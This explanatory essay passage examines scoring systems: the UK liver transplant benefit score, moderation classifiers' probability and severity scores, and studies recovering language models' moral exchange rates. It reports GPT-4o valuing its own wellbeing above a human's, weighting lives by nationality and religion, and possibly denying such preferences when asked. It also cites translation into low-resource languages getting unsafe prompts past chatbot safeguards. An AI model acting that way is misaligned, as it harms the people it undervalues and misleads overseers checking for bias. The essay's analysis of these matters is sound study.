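Treating the man first gives more total years if the woman then waits no more than about 14 months, even when years are counted without a time limit. This is the best defense of a score that favors urgent patients, but it depends on how long the others then wait. If new patients in their sixties keep joining the list above her, the woman could end up in the bottom row.

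In 2023, younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. In the example, that delay would favor treating the man first. But an average can include a smaller group who wait for years, and the example depends on the second transplant working as well as the first would have. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* quotes a warning that patients deteriorate on the list, which lowers their chances of a successful transplant.

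### Deaths before and after 2018

The main evidence for the scheme comes from Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). They built the two models from national records, then simulated allocation for a separate group of patients by need alone, by survival after transplant alone, and by the difference between the two. Allocating by the difference gave the best results, as measured by deaths on the waiting list and years of life.

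The researchers also compared outcomes before and after the launch. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell (p<0.0001) and survival from the date of joining the list improved (p=0.005), while survival after transplant did not worsen. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvements, but the p-values don't measure how large they were.

According to the transplant service's ninety-month review, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme began. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The early gains look real but have not held in every year, and some of those years included the pandemic.

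The gains are also hard to credit to the score itself. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, Angelina Wang and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced, but point out that the UK moved from regional to national lists at the same time. That change would have helped very sick patients in areas with few livers. A national list ranked only by severity might have done as well.

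Mehew and colleagues found that livers offered after the launch had higher odds of going unused, by 24% for brain-dead donors and 27% for donors whose hearts had stopped. The new scheme changed the rules only for livers from brain-dead donors, but the rise was similar in both groups, so the score probably did not cause it.

### Equal illness and unequal scores

A 2024 modeling study cited by Narayanan and colleagues tested how age affects the score. The researchers started with 2,093 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, of whom 1,808 had complete records and were sick enough to join the list. They filled in the model's other inputs with representative synthetic data and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 and over.

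| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD, the UK's measure of liver disease severity | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group scored almost twice as high as the younger group, although the two were equally ill by UKELD and by the American and European measures. Nearly all the difference came from predicted survival on the waiting list. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

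The study also reports that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients and that death rates evened out across ages. A supporter could reasonably regard the more even death rates as a success. If older patients used to die on the list more often, giving them more livers corrected an inequality, and every patient's death counts equally when death rates are compared.

The score's fairness to equally ill patients depends on whether the 598-day gap in predicted survival without a transplant is real. Older people probably die sooner at the same stage of liver disease because they tend to be frailer. But if doctors before 2018 were quicker to give livers to very sick young patients, the young people who stayed on the list were healthier, and the model may overestimate how long other young patients would survive without a transplant. According to the study, short follow-up and biased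 waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate.

### Patients with liver cancer

The clearest error concerned hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) showed in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the model predicted patients with this cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients who didn't have the cancer. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

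Narayanan and colleagues trace the mistake to using separate models for patients with and without cancer. Each model may have fitted its own patients well, but the two groups could have differed in general health, and nobody had checked what happened when the same patient moved from one model to the other.

There is a case for giving many cancer patients lower priority. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* found in American data that patients without cancer were likely to gain more from a transplant, because their livers were failing faster. But this average difference between groups can't explain why adding a tumor to a patient's record should increase her predicted survival.

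The results paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports how the service tested 14 versions of the score on 1,194 patients who were on the list in 2018–19. Between 42 and 52 patients died or became too ill for a transplant in every version, compared with 61 in reality. The number of livers offered first to a cancer patient varied far more, from 13 to 131. Many versions could therefore save about the same number of people but choose very different patients.

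The working group wanted cancer patients, who made up 21% of the list, to receive something closer to a proportionate share.

| | Deaths and removals | Livers offered first to cancer patients | Total patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 49 | 26 (5%) | 4,086 |
| Recommended update | 48 | 82 (15%) | 3,886 |

The update reduced the predicted patient-years by about 5% in order to treat cancer patients more equally. This was a reasonable choice, and it shows that the service doesn't rank patients purely by predicted benefit. The service could accept a similar reduction to help younger patients.

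Instead, the update seems to have made their position worse. Compared with the real transplants of 2018–19, the recommended version gave 39 more livers to people aged 60 and over and 25 fewer to adults under 50. The service attributed this to cancer patients being older, but only 16 more livers went to cancer patients, so this can't fully explain the shift. Part of it may come from the simulation, which always gave the liver to the highest-ranked patient, whereas doctors can decline an offer.

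The service introduced new estimates on October 4, 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer.

### Rare diseases and appeals

Some liver conditions, such as untreatable itching and livers greatly enlarged by cysts, severely reduce quality of life without badly affecting the blood tests that the models use. The UK calls most of these conditions "variant syndromes" and doesn't score patients who have them. Instead, the software gives each liver that reaches this stage a 10% chance of being offered to the variant-syndrome list, which it ranks by waiting time.

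The 10% figure is roughly these patients' share of new registrations. In the first seven and a half years, the software sent 491 of 4,910 livers to their list, and 209 of those led to transplants. A reserved share is crude, since the person who has waited longest may not need the liver most. But it guarantees a small group some livers when the designers have no good way to compare its members with everyone else.

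The service handles other groups through priority tiers. One tier is for people whose long-standing liver disease suddenly causes several organs to fail. *Liver transplantation for critically ill patients with acute on chronic liver failure* (Masson, 2024) describes a national program that gives these patients priority because so many die within a short time.

Transplant centers can appeal to a National Appeals Panel, created in 2011, on behalf of patients who don't meet the standard criteria for joining the list. Each of the UK's seven adult transplant centers has one vote, except the center that submits the appeal, and approval requires four votes. The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020 and approved 128. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 had a transplant, and 90% of those were alive five years later. Of the other 23, at least 12 died or became too ill for surgery.

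These results suggest that the panel finds people whom the ordinary criteria would have wrongly excluded. However, approval only gets a patient onto the list, where the usual ranking rules apply, so it would not help someone already on the list who thinks her score ranks her too low.

### Separate rules for children

The score mostly does not apply to children. Livers from donors under 16 go to the most urgent patients of any age first, then to children. Surgeons can also divide a healthy adult liver, giving the smaller piece to a child and the larger to an adult. If a donor meets the criteria for splitting and a suitable child is waiting, surgeons must split the liver even if an adult needs all of it. NHS Blood and Transplant explains in its selection policy that splitting benefits many children with little net effect on other patients.

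This arrangement avoids having to weigh a child's life against an adult's, since one liver can often save both. It also avoids scoring small children with a model built on adults. But a child who weighs at least 40 kg can join both lists, and then receives a Transplant Benefit Score for adult livers from models fitted to patients aged 17 and over.

A patient who joins the list at 16 can have access to livers reserved for children, but one who joins at 17 competes with people in their sixties unless she weighs 40 kg or less. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the five-year cap would understate how much young adults stood to gain, and that long waits would damage their careers and family lives.

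### The dispute over age

The dispute became public in November 2023, when the Financial Times investigated the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She had learned of the score by accident. According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary, she found that her doctors knew little about it and couldn't override it, and that there was no way to appeal. Health officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand how it worked. She worked out the effect of age herself with an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of the researchers who exposed the cancer error.

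Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that if you are under 45, however ill, "it is impossible for you to score high enough" to get priority. The transplant service replied that this was incorrect and could worry patients unduly. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 by other routes.

Those figures refute the claim that young adults are excluded, but they don't show equal treatment. The score led to about 319 transplants a year, so the 133 that went to young adults in three years were roughly 14% of the total. People aged 17 to 39 made up 17% of the list in 2018–19, so by this rough comparison they received somewhat less than their share through the score. The Edinburgh data also suggest that a young patient has to be much sicker than an older one to get the same score.

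Narayanan and colleagues mainly criticize what the model predicts. The developers chose five years because data for that period were easy to get, much as American health systems predicted cost because they had insurance claims. Public explanations of the score list its inputs in detail, which may suggest that checking the inputs is enough to judge whether the score is fair, but removing age from the inputs would not lift the five-year cap.

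The critics also object that such a formula makes it hard to consider who deserves help. Trivedi said patients found the bias especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease, while older people more often develop it through habits such as drinking. This argument is weaker than the one about lost years. Alcohol-related disease accounted for only 27% of the patients in the 2018–19 simulations, so giving all older patients lower priority would punish many people who did nothing to cause their illness.

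Narayanan and colleagues propose collecting better data, adjusting the score so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or removing age as an input. They like the last option least. If age affects how soon people die, removing it would put some older patients at greater risk.

A longer horizon is more feasible now than when the service designed the score. The current models use transplants up to the end of 2016, and doctors have had almost ten years to record whether those patients survived. But a longer horizon has its own moral problem. With no cap, the 25-year-old in the example would outrank a 60-year-old who was certain to die that week without a transplant, even if the younger patient could safely wait a year. A fairer score would need to account for each patient's chance of getting a later liver, as well as how long they would live with this one.

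### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The policy that took effect on October 3, 2025 made only small changes. It raised the number of livers that an adult program can accept at one time from three to four. It also stopped counting a donor's time in intensive care as a reason not to split a liver, which should make more livers available to children. The second change can also affect scores, which depend partly on whether the donor meets the criteria for splitting, but neither change alters the five-year cap. The ninety-month review, from the same month, found that the ages of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors had changed over time by a statistically significant amount (p=0.00066), but the ages of people joining the list had not.

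The same service has gone further with hearts. Its old rules put children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, and doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times as long. On December 2, 2026, the service announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. The News International reported the change in *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

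## Severity scores in content moderation

Content moderators decide which posts an online platform should remove or restrict. They rarely get the kind of feedback that lets doctors check a liver score against how long each patient lived. Large platforms handle billions of posts a day (Makhijani, Shah et al., *QUEST*, 2021), and nobody records how much harm each one did. Moderators rely instead on scores, which can mean either of two quite different quantities.

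### From labeled examples to an action

Developers train a harm classifier on examples that people have labeled, such as thousands of comments marked as harassment or harmless. Labels can also come from past moderation decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trained language models for moderation partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

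Training adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The classifier gives each new post a score in each category, usually between 0 and 1. The platform sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers an action. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain and otherwise ranks the post for human review. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists milder actions, such as age barriers, warning labels and no longer recommending the post.

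A score of this kind estimates the probability that a post belongs to a category. It does not measure how serious the harm would be if the post does belong there. In the expected-harm sum, the probability is p and the seriousness of the harm is s. The table shows two invented posts.

| | Probability of a violation | Seriousness if it is one | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insult | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
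| Threat to kill a named person | 0.30 | 50 | 15 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for both, the platform removes the insult and leaves the threat up, although the threat has about 16 times the expected harm.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft measure

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that scores text and images in 13 categories. OpenAI defines each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category. In its example, a frame from a war movie scores above 0.8 for violence. The frame depicts violence but probably harms hardly anyone.

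Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has four main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rates each item from 0 to 7. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the rating is meant to indicate "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content".

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 13 | 4 |
| Scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 7, or 0, 2, 4 and 6 |
| What the number means | confidence that the item fits the category | seriousness of showing it |
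| Default cut-off for text | unpublished | medium (4) |

OpenAI's documentation describes no severity score, although some of its categories separate worse cases, such as threatening harassment, from milder ones. Microsoft's documentation describes no confidence score. To calculate expected harm with either service, a developer has to supply the missing score.

Even OpenAI's scores may not be usable as probabilities. Older documentation, quoted in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI now warns that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate when it upgrades the model. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asks OpenAI to publish its cut-offs so that users don't have to guess them.

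A score of 0 can also mean that the content was never checked. OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so an image submitted without text scores 0 in that category whatever it shows. OpenAI documents this, tells developers not to submit suspected abuse images, and offers approved organizations a separate classifier for such images. But software that reads only the score would treat an unchecked image as safe, much as an untested organ counts as healthy in the SOFA score.

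Microsoft's levels are weak in a different way because they rate what the words describe more than who is in danger. One of its level 3 examples for self-harm comes from someone who has thought about self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default filter lets this request for help through, but a stricter setting would block it. The setting names are also confusing, since Microsoft calls the "low" setting the least restrictive although it flags the most content.

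### The order of the review queue

Platforms have far more doubtful posts than their reviewers can handle, so the order of review matters. Meta ranks posts by severity, virality and likelihood of violating its rules. It explains severity with the question "How likely is it that the content could lead to harm", which makes severity another probability. Taken literally, this definition would rank a post certain to cause a little distress above one with a small chance of getting somebody killed.

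Makhijani and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, describe a "review value" that depends on predicted views, severity and review time. They don't give an exact formula, but a simple version would be

priority = probability of violation × predicted views × severity / review time

This is close to an expected-harm sum in which each view counts as one person harmed. Schultz (2018), then Facebook's head of analytics, explained the reasoning in *Hard Questions*. The company defined a post's total impact as its views multiplied by the impact of each view. Views are easy to count, but Schultz admitted that Facebook couldn't numerically compare the impact of different harms, such as terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. Instead, it sorted harms into categories and prioritized the categories.

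Views are a reasonable proxy for harm when the viewers are the victims, as with scams or gory videos, but a poor one when the victim is the person the post is about. Suppose a nude image has a 90% chance of violating the rules and will get 100,000 views, while a post in a group of 40 classmates has a 60% chance of being a real threat against one of them. If the score is probability times views, the image gets 90,000 and the threat gets 24. The platform would have to rate the threat 3,750 times as severe as the image to rank them equally, assuming both take equally long to review.

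Schultz wrote that a nude image posted by a man seeking revenge on a former girlfriend would move up Facebook's removal queue. Posts in the same language and with the same suspected violation tend to share a queue, so a threat is ranked mostly against other threats. Within each queue, jobs are ordered by review value, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024). How Facebook prioritizes different kinds of harm therefore depends partly on how many reviewers work on each queue.

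*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three ranking formulas from the industry, none of which includes severity. LinkedIn has used the probability of a violation alone. Meta has used that probability multiplied by recent views, and its researchers have considered multiplying it by predicted future views.

The paper, which has two Meta employees among its authors, proposes reducing violating views by sometimes delaying review of a post until it is clearer whether the post will spread. In simulations with real YouTube view histories and invented violation probabilities, this method cut violating views by at least 3.6% compared with existing methods. It could also match their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. These gains are useful if harm grows with views, but a threat can do most of its harm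 the first time its target reads it.

Public statistics also rely mainly on views. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to violating content, and Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) calls it the best answer to how safe the platform is. Violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share was 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier, and Meta attributed the increase to world events.

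Measured prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because of changes to reviewers' training and workflow.

### A 94% catch rate

A count of caught items can hide a classifier's failure to catch the most serious ones. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 harmful items belong to a rare category, and each of these is 50 times as serious as a common item. The classifier catches 95% of the common items and 20% of the rare ones.

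| | Items | Caught | Harm per item | Total harm | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,900 | 9,405 | 1 | 9,900 | 9,405 |
| Rare | 100 | 20 | 50 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,425 (94%) | | 14,900 | 10,405 (70%) |

The company can truthfully report that it caught 94% of harmful items, but it stopped only 70% of the harm. The 80 rare items it missed made up 14% of the misses but 89% of the harm that got through.

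The count can also send engineers to work on the wrong problem. Suppose they have time for only one of two improvements.

| | Items caught | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 94.3% | 69.8% |
| Catch 99% of common items | 98.2% | 72.5% |
| Catch 60% of rare items | 94.7% | 83.3% |

A team that reports the number of items caught would choose the first improvement, because the second barely changes that number. But the second is better whenever a rare item is at least ten times as serious as a common one, so a rough severity weight is enough to choose between them here too.

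### Languages and coded hate

The rare category is often a language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites an experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, who translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. The share that got past a popular chatbot's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Developers claim that newer classifiers cover as many as 119 languages, but the multilingual training data consist largely of machine-translated English, which is unlikely to contain many local slurs or code words. Microsoft trained and tested its text models on eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

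Recent tests still find large gaps in detection. *SingGuard* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on toxic prompts that people wrote in many languages. About 97% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, but it caught only 45% of the harmful ones. Someone who checked only the flagged prompts would think it worked almost perfectly. On a second multilingual test, it caught 72% of the harmful prompts. A smaller model built for moderation did considerably better over the two tests, so better detection is possible.

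OpenAI's moderation service did far worse on another multilingual test, *BabelSafe* (2026), where it caught almost none of the unsafe items. A result that extreme may partly reflect a mismatch between the test's rules and OpenAI's categories. Such a mismatch would still matter to a developer who assumed the categories covered everything harmful.

Automated moderation has gaps in English as well. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services in 2024, including Perspective, owned by Google's parent company. The table compares three of them on explicit hate speech and on implicit hate speech, which uses stereotypes or coded language instead of slurs.

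| | Explicit hate missed | False alarms | Implicit hate missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

The services also flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or reclaiming slurs. In one test with 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service marked 385 as toxic. Some of these products have changed since the audit. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the Microsoft service in the audit gave only yes-or-no answers and handled only English. Content Safety has severity levels and supports other languages.

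Meta has moved quickly toward newer moderation systems, which it says work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before (Meta, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models have taken over roughly half of Meta's human review requests. Meta says the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all posts depends mainly on the most common languages.

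Meta's error rate for removals also depends on what it divides by. About 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026, so roughly one in 11 or 12 was a mistake. Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter, which sounds much better because nearly all content is harmless. With hundreds of billions of posts, even 0.05% would be at least 100 million mistakes. Conspicuous examples from the fall of 2026 include restrictions on the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida, all of which Meta blamed on system errors, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

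### Two kinds of photograph

In 2016 Facebook removed a famous 1972 photograph of Kim Phúc, a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl, running naked from a napalm attack. A Norwegian writer had posted it in a series about images that changed the history of warfare. Facebook then deleted copies posted by the newspaper Aftenposten and Norway's prime minister, and reversed its decision only after widespread protest.

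Reuters later reported that Facebook had shown moderators this photograph in training as an example of what to remove. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because if people label the photograph as a violation, a classifier that learns their labels perfectly will remove it every time.

In the second case, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin in 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures as possible child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported in 2022.

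An image classifier has access to a picture but not to the reason somebody took it. A low threshold for flagging images makes sense because missing real abuse is so serious, but it guarantees some false alarms. Meta's platforms alone sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse in the last quarter of 2025. If one in 1,000 were mistaken, that would be more than 2,600 mistaken reports.

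The worst harm to the father came from what Google did after the score. It could have kept the same threshold and still restored his account once the police cleared him. Meta says people will continue to play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to law enforcement, and they should keep that role in both.

### Cruelty to animals

None of OpenAI's 13 categories mentions animals. A video frame of someone beating a dog might still score highly for violence, because that category covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury" without specifying humans. Instructions for poisoning a neighbor's cat might count as advice on illegal acts. But without a separate category or label, a platform that relies on these scores can't set a threshold for animal cruelty or measure how much of it the classifier misses.

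Microsoft's scheme does better. It rates images of animal abuse and text that explains how to hurt an animal as medium, and bullfighting as low. Its example of level 0 for hate is "I hate cats", which seems right because the remark doesn't threaten any particular cat.

The levels still measure the effect of showing an image, not what happened to the animal. Slaughterhouse images get the same medium rating as animal abuse, so a filter at that level would block an investigator's evidence of cruelty along with a video made for people who enjoy it. A platform that wanted to protect animals would allow the evidence, which may prevent suffering, and block the video, which may reward someone for causing it.

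### The case for coarse levels

Four severity levels have practical advantages over a score with several decimal places. Two reviewers are more likely to agree that a post is "medium" than that it deserves 57 out of 100. Makhijani and colleagues report that some reviews take only a few seconds, which leaves no time for finer distinctions. Levels also make appeals easier, because a user can argue that her post fits the published definition of "low" but has little basis for disputing a score of 0.58. A written definition can also stay the same when a company replaces its model.

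Meta has made a similar argument for simple rules. It told the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that it prefers reviewers not to infer a poster's intent, to reduce "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". That is a fair point, but the case in question weakens it. Two reviewers had removed a post that the rules allowed as reporting, and Meta couldn't explain why, because reviewers don't have to record their reasons.

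The main danger of severity levels is that people will do arithmetic with them. On Microsoft's short scale, the highest level is 6 and the lowest above zero is 2, but nothing implies that level 6 content is three times as bad as level 2 content. If the common items in the earlier example were level 2 and the rare ones level 6, using the levels as weights would give the result that the classifier had stopped 93% of the harm. With the true ratio of 50, the figure is 70%. A platform can avoid this error by using levels for decisions and appeals, and giving each level a separate weight when it adds up harm.

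### Thresholds, weighted training and human review

Short of asking a language model to weigh the harms directly, a platform can protect rare categories by lowering their thresholds. If M is the harm of missing a violation and F is the harm of a false alarm, acting on a post is worthwhile when its probability p satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold for flagging an item is a 50% probability of harm if missing a harmful item is as bad as flagging a harmless one, and about 2% if a miss is 50 times as bad. Setting the threshold this way requires calibrated scores and a classifier that already tends to score the rare harmful items above harmless ones.

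Perspective's results illustrate the second condition. On explicit hate speech, its AUC was 0.97, so it ranked nearly all hateful comments above harmless ones, and a lower threshold could have caught many of the 21% it missed. On implicit hate speech, its AUC was only 0.74, and any threshold that caught most hateful posts would also have flagged many harmless ones.

What happens to a flagged post matters as much as the threshold for flagging it. Suppose the 10,000 harmful items are among a million posts, and a lower threshold raises the number of rare items caught from 20 to 60 but also flags 0.5% of the 990,000 harmless posts. That is 4,950 false alarms for 40 more catches. If wrongly removing a post does as much harm as missing a common item, automatic removal does 4,950 units of harm to prevent 2,000. If reviewers check the posts first, and each check counts as a tenth of a unit of harm,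 the total falls to about 500. The lower threshold is then worthwhile, provided the reviewers usually judge correctly.

Cost-weighted training builds the difference in seriousness into the classifier. Training normally minimizes a total error in which every example counts equally, so a classifier can do well while almost ignoring a rare category. The weighted version is

error = −Σ cᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

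Here yᵢ is 1 if example i belongs to the category and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the classifier's score, and cᵢ is the penalty for getting that example wrong. Setting cᵢ to 50 for the rare items has the same effect as putting 50 copies of each into the training data.

Copies contain no new information, so a classifier trained on copies of 20 rare examples may memorize them. New examples can help more. OpenAI added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier model, and the model's average score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

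Weighting also changes what the scores mean. With a weight of 50, a post with a 2% chance of belonging to the rare category gets a score of about 51%. A 50% threshold then does roughly what a 2% threshold would do with ordinary training, so a platform can get much of the benefit by lowering the threshold instead of retraining. If the platform also multiplies the weighted score by severity in its review queue, it counts severity twice. Training the classifier to estimate probabilities and applying the weights afterward is cleaner.

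Human review helps most when some time is reserved for rare categories. Otherwise, common posts with many views can fill the reviewers' day, especially when they can check only a small part of the queue. Gocmen and colleagues simulated review capacities of 1% to 20%. Reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time would work like the UK's practice of reserving a share of livers for patients with variant syndromes.

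To calculate a miss rate, reviewers also have to look at posts that the classifier passed. Random samples have to be large when the harm is rare. If there are 80 missed items among a million posts, the rule of three implies a sample of about 37,500 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers can find missed items faster among user reports and posts that scored just below the threshold, but a miss rate calculated that way leaves out harm that neither users nor the classifier suspected.

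## Language models that weigh lives and animals

A platform can also skip severity levels and ask a language model which of two posts is worse. The answers imply moral weights even though nobody has written them down. A model that regularly rates a threat against one person as worse than the same threat against another is giving the two people different weights, even if its developers never intended that.

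### From choices to an exchange rate

Researchers can recover these weights from the model's choices. They offer it many pairs of outcomes, make it pick one from each pair, and look for the set of numbers, called utilities, that best explains the picks. A common formula is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ is the bell-curve function that converts the difference between two outcomes' averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If the square root equals 1 and the averages differ by 1, the model picks the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time.

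To compare lives, researchers vary the number of people saved and fit a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The constant b is the utility of saving one person, and a sets how fast utility rises with the number saved. Because utility depends on the logarithm of that number, saving ten people instead of one adds as much utility as saving 100 instead of ten.

Suppose a model picks saving one person from country A over saving one from country B 84% of the time. The utility gap is then 1, so b is 1 for A if we set it to 0 for B. The model also picks saving ten people from B over saving one from B 87.5% of the time, a gap of 1.15, which makes a equal to 0.5. The number of people from B that the model treats as equal to one person from A is the N that solves

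0.5 ln N = 1, so N = e² ≈ 7.4

This number is called an exchange rate, and small changes in the model's answers can move it a long way.

| Picks one person from A over one from B | Utility gap | People from B equal to one from A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 69% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 84% | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| 93% | 1.5 | 20 |

A high rate can also come from a model whose choices depend only weakly on numbers. If a were 1 instead of 0.5, the same 84% preference would give a rate of 2.7.

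### GPT-4o's exchange rates

The best-known use of this method is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The researchers asked each model to choose between two outcomes 20 times, ten in each order, and it could answer only "A" or "B". They used about 9,000 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92% of choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random.

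They then estimated exchange rates between lives and found that GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. It ranked the countries, from most to least valued, as Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Arctotherium, in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, estimates that it valued a Nigerian life roughly 20 times as much as an American life.

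The researchers also compared the wellbeing of individuals, measured in years of healthy life. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some public figures. The method also works for animal species. The paper mentions models that favored AIs over animals, but it gives no exchange rates by species.

Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences if someone asks directly. A developer who checks for bias by asking "Do you value all lives equally?" would therefore learn very little.

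### What the question leaves open

The researchers asked GPT-4o which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, given two "observations". Mazeika and colleagues concede that each model can assume its own starting point, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to news of the cure. Similarly, a model might assume that a sick American would probably get treatment anyway and that a sick Nigerian would not. It could then rate the Nigerian's rescue as better news without valuing her life more. Such assumptions wouldn't explain the gap between atheists and Christians, but GPT-4o's preferences between religions, like those between nationalities, became much weaker when the question was reworded.

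Another problem is that the forced choice between "A" and "B" doesn't let the model rate two outcomes as equal. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when the amount rose to $10,000 and the car when the amount fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and that averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split. Averaging is a good answer to the objection that the results only reflect a habit of picking the first option, because that habit would average out to an exchange rate of 1.

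It is a weaker answer to the charge that the test format turns a faint leaning into a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that measured cultural preferences can be artifacts of test design, and show that a rating scale with a neutral option can give very different results from one without. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) asked models whether a girl or a boy had written a phrase that gave no clue. When forced to choose, two models answered "girl" more than 80% of the time, but most of the models chose "can't tell" when they could.

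Wording can also determine whether a model answers at all. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of earlier trolley-problem tests, finds that asking for advice ("Should I pull the lever?") can make a model refuse to answer, and concludes that no wording is neutral.

Exchange rates also seem to depend on whether a model reasons before answering. In a comment quoted in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika said that reasoning first brings the rates much closer to 1. Another commenter took this to mean that the effect disappears entirely in reasoning models, which is a stronger claim than Mazeika's. A platform that screens billions of posts has a financial reason to skip this step.

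### One model, several sets of weights

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether small changes to the prompt affected the utilities. They translated the questions, added typos, relabeled the options and put unrelated software logs in front, and the utilities stayed strongly correlated. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made a larger change by giving the model a task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models could reason before they answered.

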